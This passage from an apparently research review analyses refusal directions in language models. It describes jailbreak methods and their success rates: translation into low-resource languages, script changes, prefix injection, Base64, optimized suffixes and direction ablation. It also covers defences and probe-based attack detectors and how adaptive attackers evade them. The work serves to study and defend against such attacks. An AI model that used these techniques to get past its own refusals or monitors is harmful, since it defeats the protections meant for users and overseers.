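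Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, looked for where the process fails. They changed 385 harmful prompts and 385 matched harmless ones in four ways in each of 18 languages: plain translation, translating only the harmful words, rewriting translations in another script, and translating back and forth. They tested Llama, Qwen and Aya models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. With plain translation, Llama's average attack success rate rose from about 8% in languages with the most training data to over 70% in those with less. Success also varied with the script. Attacks in Korean written in Latin letters succeeded 99% of the time on Llama, while those in French written in Cyrillic almost never succeeded on the other two models.

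Probes separated harmful from harmless prompts well in most languages, including some in which the models seldom refused. Ifebi and colleagues infer that the models represent the harm but that the signal along the refusal direction is too weak to reach the threshold. In Yoruba and Zulu, the probes' performance fell towards chance in late layers, so the representation of harm itself seems to break down in those languages. Ifebi and colleagues also fitted a five-dimensional refusal cone to English activations. Only its first direction separated harmful from harmless prompts well across languages, and even that direction hardly separated them in the languages with the least data.

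One measurement counts against the idea that refusal fails because it receives too little harm signal. If that were the cause, languages with a stronger harm signal should also have a stronger refusal signal. The two were positively correlated in Qwen (0.53), but negatively correlated in Llama (−0.68) and Aya (−0.79).

The angles that Ifebi and colleagues report between languages are also hard to interpret. The direction their probes used in English was nearly at right angles to those used in the languages with the least data. But 770 prompts do not determine a direction precisely in a space with thousands of dimensions, so two probes trained on different English prompts might also differ considerably. Comparing two such probes would show how much of the angle comes from language. Ifebi and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. They also count any reply that is not a refusal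 as a success, so some of the highest success rates may include answers of little use to an attacker.

On balance, the multilingual evidence supports the idea that a direction shared across languages controls refusal. The evidence is much weaker that jailbreaks in other languages work by suppressing this direction, because harmful prompts in those languages may never have activated it strongly.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

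Wei and colleagues proposed an explanation of jailbreaks that does not mention activations. They argue that safety training fails in two ways, one of which is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and an attacker can set these aims against each other. In prefix injection, for example, the attacker tells the model to begin its answer with an agreeable opening. Training rewards the model for obeying this harmless instruction, and in ordinary text a refusal rarely follows such an opening. When Wei and colleagues replaced the agreeable opening with a neutral greeting, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers.

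Mismatched generalization arises because pretraining covers a far wider range of text than safety training does. The model can therefore follow requests in forms, such as Base64, that it was not trained to refuse.

Wei and colleagues used both ideas to design new attacks and tried them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. These attacks succeeded on over 96% of the prompts evaluated, including all 32 taken or adapted from the developers' safety testing. The two ideas thus correctly predicted what kinds of attack would work, which geometric studies have seldom attempted. But they are so broad that almost any successful jailbreak would fit one of them in hindsight, and they do not predict which individual prompts will fail.

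The two explanations often answer different questions. Wei and colleagues explain why training leaves a weakness, and the geometric account describes what happens inside the model when an attacker exploits it. In the multiple-choice case, the instruction to give a letter is a competing objective, and the low cosine in layer 11 is one of its effects. For translated requests, the explanation from mismatched generalization is that safety training did not carry over to the language, and activations can show whether the model fails to recognize the harm or recognizes it and still does not refuse.

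The geometric and competing-objectives explanations conflict when the geometric account claims that attacks work by suppressing the refusal signal. An instruction could also get the model to comply by strengthening its tendency to agree while the refusal signal stays fully active. Results from He and colleagues on optimized suffixes in Llama-2 7B follow this pattern, so they fit competing objectives better than suppression. A geometric account could accommodate these results by adding a direction for agreement, but it would then have to predict when each direction matters.

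Combining attacks does not easily separate the two explanations. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalization by combining techniques that a model resists one at a time, on the theory that the combination is further from anything in safety training. But the refusal direction could also explain why a combination works. Suppose a request's projection onto that direction is 5, the model refuses above 3, and each technique lowers the projection by 1.5. The model would still refuse after one technique, at 3.5, but comply after two, at 2. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to measure the projection under each technique alone and then predict which combinations succeed.

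### From open models to frontier models

Almost all the evidence about refusal directions comes from open models, most with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Outside researchers can send prompts to a closed model, but they cannot read or edit its activations, so when Wei et al. and Zhu et al. tested commercial models, they could report only how the models behaved.

Developers have published some measurements of their models' activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes trained on Gemini's activations to detect requests related to cyberattacks. The probes did about as well as language models used as classifiers, with a fraction of the compute, but adversarial attacks still got past every method more than 1% of the time. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that linear probes were competitive with fine-tuned classifiers on a fixed set of jailbreaks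 concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These results are evidence that activations separate harmful requests from harmless ones, but they do not show that a refusal direction controls a frontier model's behaviour, or that successful jailbreaks move the model's activations along it.

Separating harmful prompts from harmless ones does not guarantee control over refusal. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, a harm detector for Codestral-Mamba 7B, an open code model with little safety training, flagged every jailbroken harmful prompt tested. But amplifying the refusal direction never made the model refuse, and at high strengths its output broke down instead. Frontier models have much more safety training, so their refusals may be easier to steer.

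Cipher attacks are harder to test because the small models whose activations researchers can inspect often cannot read encoded requests that frontier models can. A developer with access to the activations of a model that can read them could compute a direction from plain English requests, fix the threshold, and then record the projection onto that direction while the model decodes matched harmful and harmless requests. Comparing successful and failed attempts that use the same cipher would then show whether the projection predicts success for an attack that was not used to compute the direction.

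## Using the geometry to defend a model

Building a defence also tests a geometric account. If different attacks all work by causing the same change in a model's activations, a model trained to keep refusing despite that change should resist attacks absent from its training data. HARC, which trains harmfulness and refusal together, was one such test, and code attacks still mostly worked against it. The defences here target jailbreak prompts, unlike methods that protect a fixed subspace of the weights during fine-tuning.

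### Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training

Other defences are usually compared with two from 2024, circuit breakers and latent adversarial training. Circuit breakers turn the model's activations on harmful content away from their original direction, which often makes the model produce meaningless text instead of a harmful answer. Latent adversarial training alternates between searching for a change to the activations that makes a harmful answer more likely and updating the weights so that the model refuses despite the change.

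In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) argue that adversarial attacks all work by removing the refusal direction. They therefore ablated that direction during training instead of searching for attacks. Their method made three models more robust to a wide range of attacks and took much less computation than earlier adversarial training.

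### Ablating the refusal direction at random

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, developed this idea into a method called DeepRefusal. They first compute one refusal direction from the original model, as Arditi and colleagues did, and keep it fixed. During fine-tuning, they select each layer with probability *p*, and within a selected layer they ablate the direction at each token with probability *p*. When *p* is 0.5, this affects about a quarter of layer-token pairs. A component along the refusal direction that is written once at a given token would survive ten layers only about 6% of the time (0.75 to the tenth power). To keep refusing, the model has to write the component again in later layers or rely on something else.

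The training data contained 2,000 harmful requests, 4,000 ordinary conversations and 500 harmless prompts of the kind that models often refuse by mistake. In some examples, the refusal came after 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, a technique that Xie and colleagues took from Qi and colleagues. The model was therefore trained to refuse both without its refusal direction and after it had begun to comply.

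The table shows how often attacks succeeded on Llama-3 8B after different kinds of training. The ablation attack uses a refusal direction recomputed from the defended model. The last column gives the share of 200 harmless prompts that the model refused.

| Training | Code attack | Optimized suffix | Ablation | Prefilling | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 58.8% | 62.0% | 83.5% | 82.7% | 39.5% |
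| Refusals after harmful openings, *p* = 0 | 46.7% | 50.0% | 77.7% | 3.0% | 20.0% |
| The same, *p* = 0.1 | 14.0% | 34.0% | 79.7% | 0.0% | 22.0% |
| The same, *p* = 0.3 | 0.8% | 22.0% | 73.5% | 0.0% | 23.5% |
| The same, *p* = 0.5 | 0.0% | 2.0% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 28.5% |
| The same, *p* = 1 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 49.5% |
| *p* = 0.5, no harmful openings | 5.2% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 83.7% | not reported |

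Code attacks and suffixes succeeded less often as *p* rose, even though neither was in the training data. This is good evidence that training against an internal change can protect a model from unfamiliar prompts. The model trained only on refusals rejected more harmless prompts than the *p* = 0.5 version but still failed against most code attacks, so a general increase in caution doesn't explain the improvement. However, Xie and colleagues did not test whether ablating a random direction during training would help as much.

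The results were less uniform in the three other models. In Llama-2 7B, refusal training alone cut the success rate of code attacks from 49.0% to 0.4%, so ablation could add almost no further protection. In Gemma 7B, DeepRefusal cut the rate from 89.6% to 0%. But in Mistral 7B, code attacks still succeeded 73.5% of the time, compared with 86.5% before training and 15.4% with circuit breakers. Mistral also refused only 8.5% of harmless prompts after DeepRefusal, the lowest rate of the four models, so some of the protection in the others may come from a general tendency to refuse more prompts.

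Xie and colleagues also tested the models on an existing set of harmful requests in five languages. The undefended models answered between 4% and 57% of the requests, depending on the model and language, and the defended models answered at most 6%. This fits the evidence that languages share a refusal direction, but the researchers did not compare their defense with ordinary refusal training.

In this study, Llama-3's score on school mathematics fell from 75.4 to 42.8 with circuit breakers, a drop that Xie and colleagues attribute to nonsense output. The 42.8 figure is doubtful, because their table lists the same two benchmark scores, 58.82 and 42.84, for both Llama-3 and Mistral with circuit breakers. A later study found that circuit breakers lowered Llama-3's mathematics score only from 78.3 to 76.7.

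### Simulating jailbroken activations

In that later study, *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues wanted a defence that did not depend on examples of attacks, because an existing steering defence had generalized poorly. Attacks were scored from 0 to 100 by how specific and harmful the model's replies were. Training the existing defence only on optimized suffixes cut the suffix attack's score on Mistral 7B from 63.3 to 8.8, and the average score of five other attacks from 59.0 to 32.3. Adding a second type of attack to the training data nearly eliminated that attack but barely affected the remaining four. The partial transfer suggests that the attacks have something in common, but the defence must also have fitted features specific to the attacks it was trained on.

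Chen and colleagues simulate jailbreaks without using any attack prompts. They look for vectors that cause large, consistent changes in a later layer when added to an early one, and they penalize vectors that point in similar directions. The search criteria don't involve refusal, but many of the vectors found switch it off. Of 128 vectors found for Llama-3 8B, an average of 62 made the model comply with a given harmful request, and the average cosine similarity between vectors was only 0.06. Many different directions can evidently produce compliance, so counting the directions that can switch refusal off is little help in estimating how many of them real attacks use.

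The defence itself is a small network that assigns a number to every activation. One can picture the number as a height. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Find vectors that move the activations of refused requests to places where the landscape is nearly flat, so that the current defence would hardly correct them.
2. Reshape the landscape so that refusals lie on high ground, the simulated jailbreaks lie on steep slopes, and harmless requests lie on level ground.

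When the model processes a new prompt, the defence moves the model's activation uphill in several small steps. A jailbroken activation should climb towards refusal, while a harmless one should barely move. The direction of the correction depends on where the activation is, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere.

Chen and colleagues tested six types of attack, including suffixes, rewritten requests and prompts that contain a few examples. Each cell below gives the average attack score, then the share of harmless borderline questions that the model refused.

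| Model | No defence | Circuit breakers | Latent adversarial training | Simulated jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 14.9 / 7.4% | 3.9 / 49.0% | 5.1 / 38.4% | 4.0 / 16.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.7 / 1.7% | 5.4 / 83.3% | 6.7 / 32.3% | 5.3 / 20.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.3 / 4.6% | 5.7 / 35.5% | 5.8 / 28.3% | 4.5 / 23.3% |

The new defence protected the models about as well as circuit breakers and caused far fewer false refusals. Some of that advantage may come from its training data, which included 500 borderline prompts from the benchmark that also supplied the test questions. False refusals still rose sharply, from 1.7% to 20.7% in Mistral. When an attacker optimized suffixes against the defended Mistral model, the suffix score rose from 7.1 to as much as 15.5, still well below the undefended model's 63.3.

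To find out why the defence generalizes, Chen and colleagues compared simulated jailbreaks with real ones. They took the ten directions along which activations varied most within each type of real attack, then measured how much of the simulated activations' squared length lay along those directions. This share grew during training as attack scores fell. In a version without the search for weak spots, the share stayed low and attack scores fell less.

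The comparison between versions is more informative than the trend, because almost any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate. Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as an aid to interpretation and do not claim it proves causation. They calculated the overlap from only the 20 simulated activations that best matched each attack, so most of the simulated jailbreaks could still be unlike real ones.

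### Matching activations in reasoning models

Activation consistency training starts from pairs of prompts, a plain harmful request and a jailbreak that rewrites it. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, applied it to five reasoning models. The two prompts in a pair usually share only the last six or so tokens, which are the markers that end the user's message and open the model's reasoning. A frozen copy of the original model processes the plain request, and training adjusts the model so that the rewritten request produces the same activations at those markers. The loss is the sum, over all layers and shared tokens, of

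|*h*(rewritten request) − *h*₀(plain request)|²,

where *h*₀ is the frozen model's activation and *h* is the activation of the model in training. A similar term on harmless prompts keeps their activations near the original values.

This loss supervises only a few tokens, however long the model's reasoning is. Shah and colleagues tested an alternative that trains the model to answer the rewritten request with the whole chain of thought and answer that the original model gave to the plain one. Each model trained on about 100 pairs. The table shows results before and after activation training, first for fixed jailbreaks and then for an attacker model trained separately against each target. The last column gives accuracy on MMLU.

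| Model | Fixed jailbreaks | Trained attacker | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% → 4.5% | 94% → 1% | 83.1% → 75.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.6% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 80.3% → 75.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 63.2% → 2.4% | 100% → 14% | 60.9% → 57.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 73.5% → 11.2% | 88% → 33% | 69.6% → 66.9% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0% → 1.0% | 97% → 0% | 75.9% → 70.1% |

Training on full replies was less reliable against the trained attacker, which still succeeded on 30% of requests in Qwen3 8B and 57% in Gemma, but this training usually reduced accuracy less. Shah and colleagues did not run a benchmark of false refusals on the defended models, so some of the protection could come from refusing too much. The fixed test used requests held out from training, but no new types of attack. Its jailbreaks, like the training pairs, came from PAIR or similar rewriting, so the test doesn't measure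 whether the defence would stop personas or ciphers.

All five defended models still refused at least 98% of the time when Shah and colleagues replaced their reasoning with a chain of thought in which the original model had decided to comply. Most of the models trained on full replies lost much of their protection in the same test. In the models Yamaguchi and colleagues studied, the opening of the reasoning often determined the outcome. Activation training seems to settle the refusal before the reasoning begins, at the markers where the training was applied.

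Shah and colleagues then looked for a direction behind this change. For each layer, they subtracted the original model's activations on jailbreaks from the defended model's, averaged the differences and scaled the result to length 1. In Qwen3 8B, adding this direction to the original model at a strength of 5 made it refuse 61% of jailbreaks and none of the harmless prompts. At a strength of 10, it refused all of the jailbreaks and 21% of the harmless prompts. Subtracting the direction from the defended model at the same strength lowered its refusal rate on jailbreaks to 1%.

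This direction has a closer connection to attacks than an ordinary refusal direction does. Training pushed the defended model's activations on jailbreaks towards the original model's activations on plain requests. If it succeeded, the direction is approximately

(original model on plain requests) − (original model on jailbreaks),

which is the reverse of a jailbreak vector like those of Ball and colleagues. Adding it therefore puts back, on average, what the rewriting took away. This is nearly the restoration test that the mechanism claim needs, except that Shah and colleagues chose the strength by its effect on behaviour instead of restoring exactly the lost amount.

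The direction worked cleanly only in the two Qwen3 models, and it also made the smaller one refuse 56% of harmless prompts. In Gemma, adding it raised refusals of jailbreaks from 7% to 34%, but subtracting it left the defence intact. Phi-4-reasoning produced many empty replies, and in GPT-OSS-20B only adding the direction gave usable results. Either these models need different settings, or a single vector describes the effect of their training less well.

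### Probes as attack detectors

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and use its activations to detect attacks, as Latent Guard does. Such detectors add very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, from the AI company Anthropic, estimates that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

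Anthropic's probe scores each token of a conversation, including the reply as the model writes it. Its training labels apply to whole conversations, but a harmful conversation may begin innocently, so the training loss gives most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores. The loss also averages scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd token does not raise an alarm. The probe worked best when it used all layers at once, missing about 1.4% of successful jailbreaks in a fixed collection. This suggests that a direction measured in one layer probably leaves out useful information about harm.

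*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a different problem, in which probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. Suppose a probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, and 20 harmful tokens score 5 each while all other tokens score −1. The average is 2 in a prompt of 40 tokens but about −0.99 in a prompt of 10,000, so it no longer reveals the harmful passage. Google DeepMind's researchers got better results from probes that use the highest-scoring tokens or short windows instead of an average over the whole prompt.

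Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and a probe flags 95% of attacks and 1% of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, 100 are attacks, and the probe flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests. Only about 1 in 106 flagged requests is an attack, so refusing them all would block more than a hundred harmless requests for each attack stopped.

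Developers therefore use probes to choose which requests to examine further. Suppose a second classifier examines only the requests the probe flagged, and flags 95% of the attacks and 1% of the harmless requests among them. About 90 attacks and 100 harmless requests remain, so nearly half of the final flags are correct. This assumes that the two stages make different mistakes. If the second classifier tends to misjudge the same harmless requests as the probe, many more false alarms will remain.

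Anthropic tested a system of this kind on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed about 5.5% of requests to a second classifier, and the system based its final decision on a weighted sum of the two scores. It flagged 0.05% of all requests, or about one in 110 of those the probe passed on. Anthropic does not report how many of the flagged requests were attacks. If attacks made up one request in 10,000, as in the example, at most a fifth of the flags could be correct.

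The probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also caught more attacks. Anthropic measured this agreement on jailbreak attempts, so it shows that the probe and the classifier miss different attacks, but not whether they raise different false alarms.

People hired to break the complete system made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. An earlier two-stage system without a probe had five in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 48%, so the result is weak evidence that the probe made the model harder to attack. There is strong evidence that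 the probe reduced the computation needed for screening, since the new system used about an eighth as much. Attackers who adapt to a detector that reads activations can defeat it, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* acknowledges that its own techniques do not significantly reduce the success of such attacks.

### What a defence can reveal about the mechanism

A defense's success against a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence about why attacks work. Before any defensive training, GPT-OSS-20B resisted 88% of the fixed jailbreaks in Shah and colleagues' test, yet the trained attacker broke it on 94% of requests. The fixed jailbreaks' low success rate reflected the choice of prompts. Optimized suffixes are particularly unreliable as a fixed test if they were tuned to the original weights, because almost any further training might stop them from working.

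A defence can also work for reasons unrelated to the mechanism it targets. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal score exceeds its agreement score, and a plain harmful request scores 5 for refusal and 2 for agreement. One attack lowers refusal to 1, and another raises agreement to 6. If ablation training teaches the model to add 6 to its refusal score when it detects some other signal of harm, both attacks will fail, with scores of 7 against 2 and 11 against 6, even though only the first suppressed refusal. DeepRefusal's success against code attacks is therefore compatible with the claim of a universal mechanism but does not establish it.

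When Xie and colleagues trained Llama-3 with ablation but without harmful openings, ablating the recomputed refusal direction no longer produced any harmful answers, but suffixes still worked half the time. If suffixes worked only by removing that direction, they should have failed too. They probably also make an agreeing opening more likely, which would explain why adding harmful openings to the training reduced their success to 2%. This would match what He and colleagues found for suffixes in Llama-2 7B. However, the retrained model may have had a new refusal direction that the extraction method missed and the suffixes suppressed.

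Latent adversarial training left Llama-3 with the opposite weakness: suffixes succeeded 2% of the time and ablation 91%. This result is easier to reconcile with a shared mechanism, because ablation removes the component completely, while a suffix may be unable to suppress it enough once training has strengthened it.

Defensive training can also change the geometry that researchers want to test. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas and Petrova (2025) found that latent adversarial training concentrated refusal in Llama-2 7B into fewer directions. The trained model resisted ablation of directions taken from other versions of Llama-2, but ablating a model's own direction worked better on it than on those versions. Similarly, after DeepRefusal training, ablating the same model's original refusal direction never succeeded, while ablating a recomputed one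 succeeded 36.9% of the time. Refusal had partly moved to a different direction. In Labunets's experiments, training on varied refusal wording likewise made a single direction less effective. Researchers may therefore learn little about how attacks worked before training from a direction found after it.

A stronger test would start with the undefended model. Researchers would record which attacks lower the refusal projection and which leave it unchanged, then predict that ablation training will stop only the attacks that lower it. They would train two copies of the model on the same data, one with the refusal direction ablated and the other with random directions of comparable activity ablated. Mistral would be a useful case because code attacks on it still worked against DeepRefusal but mostly failed against circuit breakers. If code prompts leave Mistral's refusal projection low from the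 start and the signal of harm appears only in the reply, a defence that acts on harmful content as the model writes it would have an advantage over one that rebuilds refusal.
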